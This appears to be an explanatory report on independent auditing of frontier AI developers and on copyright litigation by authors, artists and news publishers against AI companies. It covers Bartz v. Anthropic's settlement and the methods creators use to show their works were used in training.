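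New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, and like that law it relies mainly on disclosure. Illinois went further in SB 315. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. This requirement gives auditors work and some bargaining power. But the developer owes the duty to the state, so an auditor it replaced halfway through an audit would have no obvious right to be reinstated.

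The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to using them, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the Code, evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out, the Code doesn't clarify what that means. Signatories also commit not to retaliate against accepted evaluators of released models, but this commitment doesn't in itself let an evaluator sue.

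The AI Act's strongest access right belongs to the European Commission, which can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and fine a developer that refuses to provide access. These experts don't need to sue anyone or fear losing the developer as a client. The UK's AI Security Institute is also a government body, but it has relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

None of these laws clearly gives a private auditor a right of its own to see a system or publish a finding. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would create licensed "independent verification organizations", according to Fortune (2026).

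### How financial auditors got stronger rights

A US public company also chooses and pays its financial auditor, but securities law requires it to file audited accounts every year. An auditor that refuses to approve them therefore causes the company serious trouble. A frontier developer can usually release a model without an auditor's approval.

If a financial auditor finds a material illegal act and management fails to deal with it, the law may also require the auditor to report formally to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC itself. Nobody can privately sue the auditor over the findings in that report. Each part of this procedure would have helped the auditor in the earlier example.

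A company that dismisses its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the former auditor files a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 gives auditors a right to see a company's books at all times and to demand explanations from its staff, who can commit a crime if they refuse.

In return, financial auditors carry more legal risk. Investors can sue a US auditor over false accounts that it approved for a share offering. The SEC doesn't regard an auditor as independent if the client has agreed to indemnify the auditor for the auditor's own negligence. An AI auditor might reasonably ask for an indemnity, but this could therefore count against its independence, at least if the indemnity covered careless work as well as attacks by a model under test.

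Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron despite its legal duties as an auditor. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, and collapsed the next year. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* would change

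Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors, check their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials for serious failures. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make the body harder for the industry to control.

These powers would apply to auditors, so the body couldn't by itself force a developer to open its files. It could help indirectly by forbidding accredited auditors to accept contracts with weak access or publication terms. A developer that needed an accredited audit then couldn't look for an auditor willing to accept such terms. This would work only if something, such as a law or a large customer, required the audit to be accredited.

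To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company and that their firms keep auditing separate from consulting. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those thresholds, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. They would prefer someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and would require this at their two highest levels of assurance.

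Under one proposal, an auditor wouldn't need a court to respond when a developer withholds information. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. Independent mediators would settle access disputes quickly, and arbitrators or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions. The board would receive the full report, while the public could get a summary written by the company and confirmed as fair by the auditor. An auditor could apply the term on summaries immediately, by refusing to confirm one that left out the main flaw.

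The paper also asks developers to promise not to retaliate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls more specifically for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It would also put a time limit on redactions and allow them only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

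Many of the people behind these proposals would gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and several signatories of the letter run evaluation organisations. They know from experience what goes wrong in these contracts, but they are less neutral about how much auditing the industry should have to buy.

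## How have authors and artists fared in suits against AI developers?

Authors and publishers have won one very large settlement from an AI developer, $1.5 billion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and the first payments went out in late November 2026. But the judge had ruled that training AI models on books was lawful, and Anthropic paid because it had also collected pirated copies. Other authors lost a similar case against Meta. Visual artists who sued the makers of image generators in 2023 needed 19 months just to get their main claims past motions to dismiss.

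### What Anthropic did with the books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco on August 19, 2024. Discovery showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022, mainly Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), and kept them in a permanent central library. Anthropic later spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

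Anthropic argued that all of this was fair use. US courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. In his ruling on June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately.

| What Anthropic did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained its models on books | Fair use | The use was "exceedingly transformative", and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books |
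| Scanned printed books it had bought | Fair use | A digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic owned, and Anthropic didn't share it with outsiders |
| Kept pirated copies in its library | Not fair use | Anthropic could have bought the books, so piracy took the place of sales |

The authors also argued that AI models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup didn't think copyright law protects authors from that kind of competition, and compared the argument to a complaint about schools teaching children to write well. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) pointed out that dozens of other AI copyright suits were under way at the time, so other developers could quote his ruling on training but also had a warning about piracy.

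The main issue left for trial was how much Anthropic owed for the pirated library. The authors were now very likely to win something, but three authors with a handful of books could have won at most $150,000 a book.

### From three authors to 482,460 books

In July 2025, Alsup certified the case as a class action. A judge can do this for a damages claim if the questions the claimants share outweigh those that differ between them and a class action is the best way to decide the case. The authors met this test because Anthropic had downloaded whole collections of pirated books at once, so proving what it did for one book largely proved it for the rest.

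Certifying the class also required a reliable way to tell which books were in it. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogue data that lawyers could match to US copyright registrations. Alsup refused to certify a similar class for Books3, an earlier pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, because its records were not good enough for this. Writers with books in Books3 had much the same grievance, but they could join the class only if their books were also in the other collections.

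The final list had 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed $362 million at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work, or $72.4 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. It asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification but agreed to settle before that court decided. The agreement came in late August 2025, just over a year after the case began and about three months before the planned trial.

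Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, written for lawyers outside the United States, attributes the result to a combination of features of American law. Because statutory damages were available, claimants did not have to prove lost sales for each book. US class actions for damages also include class members unless they opt out, so even authors who had never heard of the case added to the amount at stake.

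### One author alone and the whole class

The earlier expected-value test, pD − c, shows how much difference the class made. The settlement came to $3,109 for each listed book. The lawyers valued their time at $27.1 million, including work still to come, and spent another $2.6 million on experts and other expenses, for a total of $29.7 million. For an author suing alone, the table uses a cost of $125,000, the median for a small copyright case in the survey of lawyers.

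| | One author, one book | The class |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake (D) | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the case (c) | $125,000 | $29.7 million |
| Cost per book | $125,000 | $62 |
| Average gain at even odds | −$123,445 | $720 million |
| Chance of winning needed to break even | Impossible | 2% |

The cost given for the class excludes about $18 million for finding and paying its members, most of which is spent only after a win. An author suing alone might have won much more than $3,109, but in the earlier example even the $150,000 maximum was not enough to make suing worthwhile with a 50% chance of winning.

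The class members didn't have to pay $62 each up front, because their lawyers worked on contingency and advanced the expenses. The three named authors did most of what the claimants had to do. They answered discovery requests, gave depositions and travelled to hearings. The court awarded them $15,000 each for this instead of the $50,000 they had asked for.

Pooling their claims also gave half a million class members, "one-shotters" in Galanter's terms, experienced lawyers whom he would call "repeat players". The firms, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, regularly bring class actions and were representing related claimants against other AI companies.

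### What the lawyers earned

The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, then cut their request to 12.5%, or $187.5 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) awarded them $101.6 million, about 6.8%. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, thought a larger share would be a windfall given the hours they had worked.

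The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* based the lawyers' fee on their normal hourly rates, which ran from $550 to $2,250. They had recorded 22,491 hours by December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027. She multiplied the value of this time by 3.75 to reward them for the result and for the risk of earning nothing. Authors Alliance calculates in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* that they earned about $2,953 an hour. The judge held back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how they distributed the money, and she can reduce the fee if they work fewer hours than they predicted.

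A smaller fee leaves authors more money in this case, but it may affect which cases lawyers take next. If a firm's hourly rates just cover the value of its time, a multiplier of 3.75 makes a case worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above about 27%. The 12.5% fee would have meant a multiplier of 6.92 and a threshold of about 14%. Real hourly rates already include some profit, so the true thresholds are lower. A firm that expects judges to award the lower fee might take another clear piracy case but turn down a riskier one about AI training.

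### Was $1.5 billion enough?

The judge received 54 objections and comments, and many objectors thought the payment of about $3,100 was too small. It is about four times the ordinary minimum award, which is also the most common, but only 2% of the maximum. HarperCollins agreed a voluntary licence in 2024, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid more. It provided $5,000 a title for three years of AI training, split equally with the author. That deal covered selected nonfiction titles and permitted training, so it doesn't show what a pirated copy of an average book was worth.

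If the class had an 80% chance of winning at trial, refusing the settlement would have paid more on average only if the jury awarded more than about $3,900 a book. A jury angry about piracy could easily have awarded more. But Anthropic would have appealed. An award of $10,000 a book would have totalled $4.8 billion, which a court might have reduced as excessive. Martínez-Olguín wrote that judges have often worried about whether huge statutory awards to large classes are constitutional. So the size of the class gave its members bargaining power but also made a very large verdict more likely to be reduced on appeal.

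Most class members evidently preferred the money to opting out. By April 16, 2026, they had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, and only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, had arrived in time. By some estimates, fewer than 10% of people take part in a typical class settlement, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* by Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals and scams. The Authors Guild, other writers' groups and more than 170 publishers helped by supplying contact details, and notices reached people connected with 99.5% of the works. Illustrators and programmers would be harder to find this way.

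Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors thought $3,100 a title was little compensation for what they see as a continuing threat from AI companies.

### Appeals and payment

Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. According to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), no class member appealed in time. One objector posted a request to appeal on August 25, six days after the deadline. Two groups of law firms appealed on time, but only over the judge's refusal to give them a share of the fees. The settlement agreement lets payments go ahead during an appeal only about fees.

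By September, Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion of the $1.5 billion, plus interest. The lawyers counted 449,731 claimed works, about 93% of the list, and allotted $2,203.56 to each from the money received so far. They had promised payment by November 15, but the first payments were later moved to the week of November 23, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

The publisher Bloomsbury has received a first payment of £7.2 million ($9.3 million) from the Anthropic settlement, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and a half share of the first instalment on all of them would be about $15.5 million. It will probably receive more, because the first round left out books whose claimants disagreed about how to divide the money.

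Anthropic's last settlement payment of $450 million was due by September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event" if that came sooner. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's November IPO triggered the earlier deadline, which would put the payment in December 2026. The full settlement should then pay a little over $3,100 per claimed book, including interest. It amounts to less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in the IPO.

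Many authors will get only half of the payment for their book. If a publishing contract is still in force, the default for trade books is an equal split with the publisher, while the split for educational works depends on the contract. Authors who published their own books or got their rights back can keep the full payment. Writer Beware calls publishers the big winners, since a company with thousands of titles collects thousands of half shares. Publishers also helped find authors, which probably raised the number of claims.

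### Who the registration rule left out

To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's product number). The copyright owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office both within five years of first publication and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

Suppose a novel was published in March 2020 and Anthropic downloaded it in June 2021. The class includes the book if its publisher registered the copyright in January 2021, but not if the publisher waited until September 2021. The class also excludes a novel published in 1990 and registered in 1997, even though the registration came more than two decades before the download.

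Each condition made the case simpler. Under US law, registration within five years of publication counts as evidence of a valid copyright and of the facts on the certificate. Registering in time also kept statutory damages available. The ISBN or ASIN connected the pirated file to the certificate. Without these conditions, the court might have had to examine ownership and losses book by book, and might have refused to certify the class.

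The 482,460 listed works equal about 7% of the seven million downloaded copies. The collections contained many duplicates and other files that couldn't qualify, so the remaining 93% doesn't measure how many owners unfairly went unpaid. But the registration rule shut out many real authors. Writer Beware quotes one whose publisher failed to register three books and would still collect half the payment on the two it did register. Eight Italian publishers asked the court to widen the list. Most countries don't require registration for copyright, so a foreign author had little reason to register in the United States before learning of the piracy.

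The court told people whose works were not on the settlement list that they had lost nothing, because they kept their claims. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) presents this as reassurance. The court was right as a matter of law, but these claims are worth very little money, since someone who registered late can usually claim only an actual loss. It makes no sense to spend $125,000 to recover the price of one book, or even a $5,000 licence fee. The usual time limit for US copyright claims is three years, so many of these claims will also expire before anyone finds a cheaper way to bring them.

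Registration is cheap for a novelist. Under the fee schedule in place since 2020, registering a single work by one author online costs $45. If a future settlement paid the author $1,550 (half of $3,100), a 3% chance of receiving it would justify the fee. The fee increase approved in 2026 raises that threshold by less than one percentage point for each extra $10.

An illustrator who registers 200 pictures a year separately fares much worse, paying $9,000 in fees, and each $10 increase in the fee adds $2,000 a year. Photographers can register up to 750 published photographs in one application, but other visual artists have had fewer ways to register in bulk. The increase will therefore matter most to people who make many small works and expect to earn little from each.

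### What the settlement did not cover

Class members gave up claims over how Anthropic obtained and copied their books before August 25, 2025, including any claim over training. They can still sue over what its models produce, such as passages copied from a novel, and over anything the company does with their books from that date on. This release is much narrower than the one in Google's proposed book-scanning settlement, which a judge rejected in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims.

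Anthropic must also destroy its pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to keep them. Some objectors wanted it to delete its models, credit sources in its answers or set up a licensing scheme, but the judge said these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic said it had not used LibGen or PiLiMi to train any language model it released commercially. If that is true, deleting the released models would have made little sense as a remedy for this piracy.

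The settlement also left Alsup's ruling on training in place, since the authors could no longer appeal it and Anthropic had no reason to. Galanter expected repeat players to aim for this kind of outcome. Anthropic may not have settled with that in mind, since it could have owed billions. But OpenAI is now relying on the ruling in New York, where Copyright Alliance (2026), a group representing copyright owners, argued in part of its brief that the judge should not follow it.

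### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same federal court disagreed with him about market harm in a very similar case, but the authors still lost. Thirteen writers, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta had also taken from pirate sites.

Judge Vince Chhabria thought that AI training could harm authors by filling the market with quick, cheap competing books, even if the model copied no passages. He called this market dilution, and said it would often make unlicensed training unlawful. The writers hardly argued this, and instead argued that Llama could repeat parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. The evidence showed that Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words from any book. Chhabria rejected the licensing argument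 as circular, because copyright owners are entitled to fees only for uses that the law reserves to them.

Meta's expert had found no effect on sales of the writers' books, and the writers had no real evidence of dilution. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training but wrote that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments". He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them. His ruling bound only the thirteen writers because he had not certified a class.

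More money might have helped the writers, since it could have paid for an expensive economic study of whether AI-written books were reducing sales in some genres. But money wasn't their only problem. Chhabria had earlier criticised their lawyers for doing too little to advance the case, and a well-known firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, then joined them. A good lawyer with a modest budget could at least have raised the dilution argument clearly.

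*Kadrey* also makes it hard to explain *Bartz* by piracy alone, because Meta had used pirate sites too. Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library as a separate use of the books. Chhabria thought the downloading had to be judged together with the training it was for, so a finding that the training was fair largely protected the downloading as well. If the judges had been swapped, the writers who sued Meta might have done better, and there might have been no payment for the half million books in *Bartz*.

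### *Andersen v. Stability AI* and visual artists

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023. They alleged that the companies had trained image generators on billions of pictures collected from the web, including the three artists' work.

In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed the copyright claims of McKernan and Ortiz because neither had registered the works in question. Andersen had registered some of her collections, so her claim against Stability survived. Orrick dismissed most of the other claims but let the artists rewrite their complaint, and they added more artists as plaintiffs and Runway as a defendant. In August 2024, he allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. He found it plausible that the image model contained protected works in some form, and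 that Stability had encouraged infringement by distributing it. The court later scheduled the trial for April 2027, more than four years after the artists sued.

Visual artists' claims are harder to pool than the book claims in *Bartz*. A picture has no ISBN, and copies of it may appear on dozens of websites under different file names. One registration can cover a whole collection, so matching a training image to a certificate may take human judgment. Many artists never register their work. Artists who sue also have to show which pictures the companies used.

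Artists may have better evidence of market harm than novelists do. An image generator can produce a picture in a named illustrator's style within seconds, and a client who would have hired that illustrator can use that picture instead. Copyright doesn't protect style, but under Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution the lost commissions could still count against fair use.

### The authors who left the class

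The 350 valid opt-outs covered fewer than 0.4% of the works. Some people missed the deadline to opt out. The court kept Donald Passman, a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer, in the class but let out the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells. Esquivel learned of the settlement a day after the deadline and then had a stroke, and she said she had received no Spanish translation of the notice.

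According to Writer Beware, Esquivel and Castells are among 100 authors and publishers who opted out and have filed joined suits. Authors Alliance mentions separate suits by the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul and by John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos. Carreyrou and five other writers sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, in December 2025. They avoided a class action because they thought it would settle their claims for too little money.

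They could be right, but they need much larger awards than the class got. Suppose a joint suit covers 500 books, costs $5 million, and has an 80% chance of winning. For each book, it has to recover $10,000 in costs and the $3,109 that the owner gave up. Allowing for the chance of losing, the average award per book would have to exceed about $16,400, which is only 11% of the maximum but more than 20 times the ordinary minimum.

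Those who opted out benefit from work the class paid for. They can cite Alsup's finding on pirated libraries, though another judge doesn't have to follow it, and their lawyers can learn from how the class built its case. They could also push up the price of later settlements for everyone. If they lose, though, they will have given up a guaranteed payment.

### Fair-use rulings up to late 2026

| Case | Claimant | Result on AI training | Main reason |
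|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025, upheld on appeal in 2026) | Large information company | Not fair use | Ross used the material to build a competing product |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Three authors, later a class | Fair use, except for the pirated library | Training was highly transformative |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Thirteen authors | Fair use on this evidence | Little proof of market harm |
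| OpenAI cases in New York | Authors and news publishers | Not yet decided in November 2026 | The parties are arguing over summary judgment |

Ross Intelligence, a startup, used summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train its own legal search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court called Ross's use of the summaries "minimally transformative at best" and the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

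The copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, was the richer party and won. The ruling should help creators whose work directly competes with an AI product, perhaps including stock photographers. It probably helps novelists less, since a general chatbot does many things that a novel doesn't. The ruling binds only courts in a few eastern states and the US Virgin Islands. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong to protect the company's summaries of court decisions, which often stay close to the wording of the decisions.

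The judges in the two California cases ruled on the evidence in front of them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes, so a similar claim with better evidence could succeed. The best chance for a broader ruling on fair use is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a large group of suits against OpenAI, including the one by the New York Times. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that regards training as fair use, calls these suits the most important opportunity so far to resolve the issue.

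### Can other small claimants repeat it?

On an optimistic reading, *Bartz* shows that plaintiffs' lack of money hardly matters once their claims are pooled. Three writers sued one of the best-funded startups in the world and won a $1.5 billion settlement within about a year of filing, with lawyers who charged them nothing in advance. Anthropic had plenty of money for its defence, but that could not undo a finding that it had kept millions of pirated books. The settlement also gives law firms a reason to look for similar cases.

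The evidence so far better fits the less optimistic reading, that authors win only when piracy and registration give them a simple claim. *Bartz* had one defendant, identical conduct towards every book, fixed damages for each, and a catalogue that identified the owners. The judge also separated the piracy from the training. The Books3 class failed for lack of reliable records, and the writers who sued Meta failed for lack of market evidence. Two of the first three artists in *Andersen* lost their copyright claims because they hadn't registered. Larger groups of claimants would not by themselves solve any of these problems.

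Piracy claims may also become rarer. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a used book, scan it and train on it without paying the author. At $20 a book, all 482,460 works on the list would cost less than $10 million, compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid for pirating them, so a careful developer will buy the books. Authors would then have to challenge the training itself, which requires expensive evidence about markets in each case and is less likely to succeed.

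That could change if Stein rules against OpenAI because of harm to the market for books. Authors could then bring a class action without evidence of piracy, and law firms would have good reason to fund it. But creators who had not registered their copyrights in time would still have little to claim.

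## How can a creator prove that a work was used in training?

In a US copyright case, the creator has to prove that the developer copied the work. The developer knows, or can find out, what was in its training data, but the creator usually can't, because examining a finished model rarely reveals which works it was trained on.

A creator has to show less at the start of a suit, when the complaint needs only facts that make copying plausible. Judges often let claimants allege things that only the defendant could know. But a creator with nothing to connect the work to the model may lose before discovery begins.

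Developers used to publish more about their training data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed its main sources, including two collections it called Books1 and Books2. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model named the pirated collection Books3. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, also from 2023, gave no details of the training data and cited competition and safety as reasons. The lawsuits have since given developers another reason to disclose little about their data.

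| Method | Rough cost to the creator | What a match shows | What finding nothing shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching public datasets | Usually free | The work was in a collection that the developer may have used | Little, as most training data isn't public |
| Making the model repeat the work | Up to a few hundred dollars, plus an expert if the case goes ahead | The model very probably learned from some copy of the text | Very little |
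| Statistical tests | Similar, but an expert is essential | Little, unless the creator planted a marker | Very little |
| Court-ordered inspection | About $105,000 for a small case up to that stage, and millions for a large one | The developer had the work | The developer probably didn't have it, if the records are complete |

### Searching public datasets

The Atlantic has published online search tools for Books3 and LibGen, and the website Have I Been Trained? lets artists search LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures. Evox Productions, which owns a large database of car photographs, relied on this kind of evidence when it sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in July 2026. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026), Evox says the LAION data includes more than 100,000 links to its pictures.

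A match in a dataset is a good lead, but it doesn't prove training. LAION contains only links to pictures, and a picture may have disappeared from the web before a developer tried to download it. Developers also filter what they collect. OpenAI says it used a blocklist to remove news publishers' websites from the data it took from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A creator therefore needs evidence linking the developer to the dataset, such as a research paper or a payment. Evox alleges that Stability AI funded LAION-5B.

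### Making the model repeat the work

A creator can give a model the opening of a text and see whether the model continues it word for word. The Times attached 100 examples to its complaint in which GPT-4 had repeated long passages from its articles.

OpenAI called this a "hack" in its February 2024 motion, saying the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that included parts of the articles. The Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. On its page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation".

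If OpenAI is right about the number of attempts, the examples are poor evidence that ordinary readers use ChatGPT to get free articles. They are still strong evidence that the model learned from the text, because no prompt can make a model produce the next 300 words of an article it has never seen. (The model might have seen a copy on someone else's website, so the examples don't show where OpenAI got it.)

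With a model whose weights are public, researchers can measure this directly. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The chance that it produces a particular 50-token passage is the product of 50 such probabilities:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a 90% chance, it has only about a 0.5% chance of producing the whole passage. To produce the passage half the time, it would have to give each token a chance of about 98.6%, which is hard to explain unless the model has memorised the text.

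Computer scientists and legal scholars from Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University used this approach in a 2025 study described in Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI*. They found that one Llama model had memorised almost all of a few books, such as *1984*. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, it could reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead claimant against Meta, the figure was 0.13%. A novelist who ran this test and got a result this low could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Meta had not trained on the book.

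The method works even less well on closed models. OpenAI added a filter that blocks ChatGPT from repeating protected text, so a test today will miss passages that the model still contains. Creators who try many such prompts also risk losing their accounts, as Reid Southen did at Midjourney.

### Statistical tests

Even when a model can't recite a text, it may find the text slightly more predictable than it would have without training on it. Researchers call a test for this a membership inference attack. The simplest version calculates the model's average surprise over a text of N tokens:

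surprise = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

A low score means that the model predicted the text well, which might be because the text was in the training set or because it is full of clichés. Better versions of the test compare the score with another model's, or use only the least predictable words, since a model that wasn't trained on the text should predict those badly.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several methods of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using models whose training data is public. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. Early results had looked promising, but researchers had often compared old texts that were in the training data with newer texts that were not, so their tests may partly have detected when the texts were written.

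A court would also want to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a work was used in training. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that it is usually impossible to calculate this rate, because a claimant would need texts that are like the disputed work in every respect except that the model was not trained on them.

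A creator can get evidence that a work was used in training by planting a random marker before publishing it. Suppose a novelist writes 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random and hides it on her website. If a later model wasn't trained on that sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will rate it the most probable of the 1,000. But models tend not to retain text that appears only once in their training data, so she might have to repeat the sentence hundreds of times, and a developer that removes duplicates could delete the repeats. The method also can't help with books that are already in the data. Tests like this also require the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models often don't provide in full.

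### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

The remaining source of proof is the developer's own records. In February 2024, two months after suing, the Times asked OpenAI for documents on how it had used the newspaper's articles. Most of what is public about the next two years comes from News Plaintiffs (2026), a motion in which the Times and other news publishers ask the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. The motion is one side's account, and much of the key testimony is blacked out in the public version.

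OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. The court therefore ordered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software. At the average rate in the AIPLA survey, one lawyer and one expert would cost $36,800 for a 40-hour week in that room, excluding flights, which the author with a $150,000 claim could hardly afford.

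In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times shouldn't have been using. It argues that no data was lost, because the Times could run its searches again. The training data seems unaffected, but repeating a search costs money, and the publishers spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them.

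A separate dispute concerns Books1 and Books2, which OpenAI had deleted. Authors in the same litigation wanted the company's internal legal messages about the deletion, which might show that it knew it was breaking the law. Such proof could expose OpenAI to billions in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery, ordered OpenAI to hand over the messages. OpenAI hired Lisa Blatt, a leading Supreme Court advocate, for its appeal, and Judge Stein reversed the order in February 2026. He found its basis "clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Konnath's *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says* (2026).

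### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT had repeated their articles to real users. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated the privacy of people uninvolved in the case. The two sides later agreed that OpenAI would no longer have to keep such logs for new chats from September 26, 2025.

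The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million chats and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang insisted on all 20 million, with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). The publishers could cite Anthropic's agreement to produce five million exchanges in a suit by music publishers.

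OpenAI's privacy objection is serious. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking. ChatGPT's users also had no lawyer of their own in the case. But OpenAI's first attempt to protect them made the evidence nearly useless. The sample it produced in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, about 950 per chat. Wang called the data "unusable". A better version arrived on January 22, about a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

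On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter, so they should better show what the model itself would repeat. Wang also found that OpenAI's main witness on the subject had not been properly prepared, and ordered a second deposition.

The publishers' sanctions motion, filed that July, relies on what the witness said the second time. They allege that OpenAI had been able all along to search its training data and chats for their articles, through an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and had already done so. They also say it deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, including some after Wang's order. They ask the court to award their legal fees, bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats, and find that ChatGPT systematically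 repeated their work.

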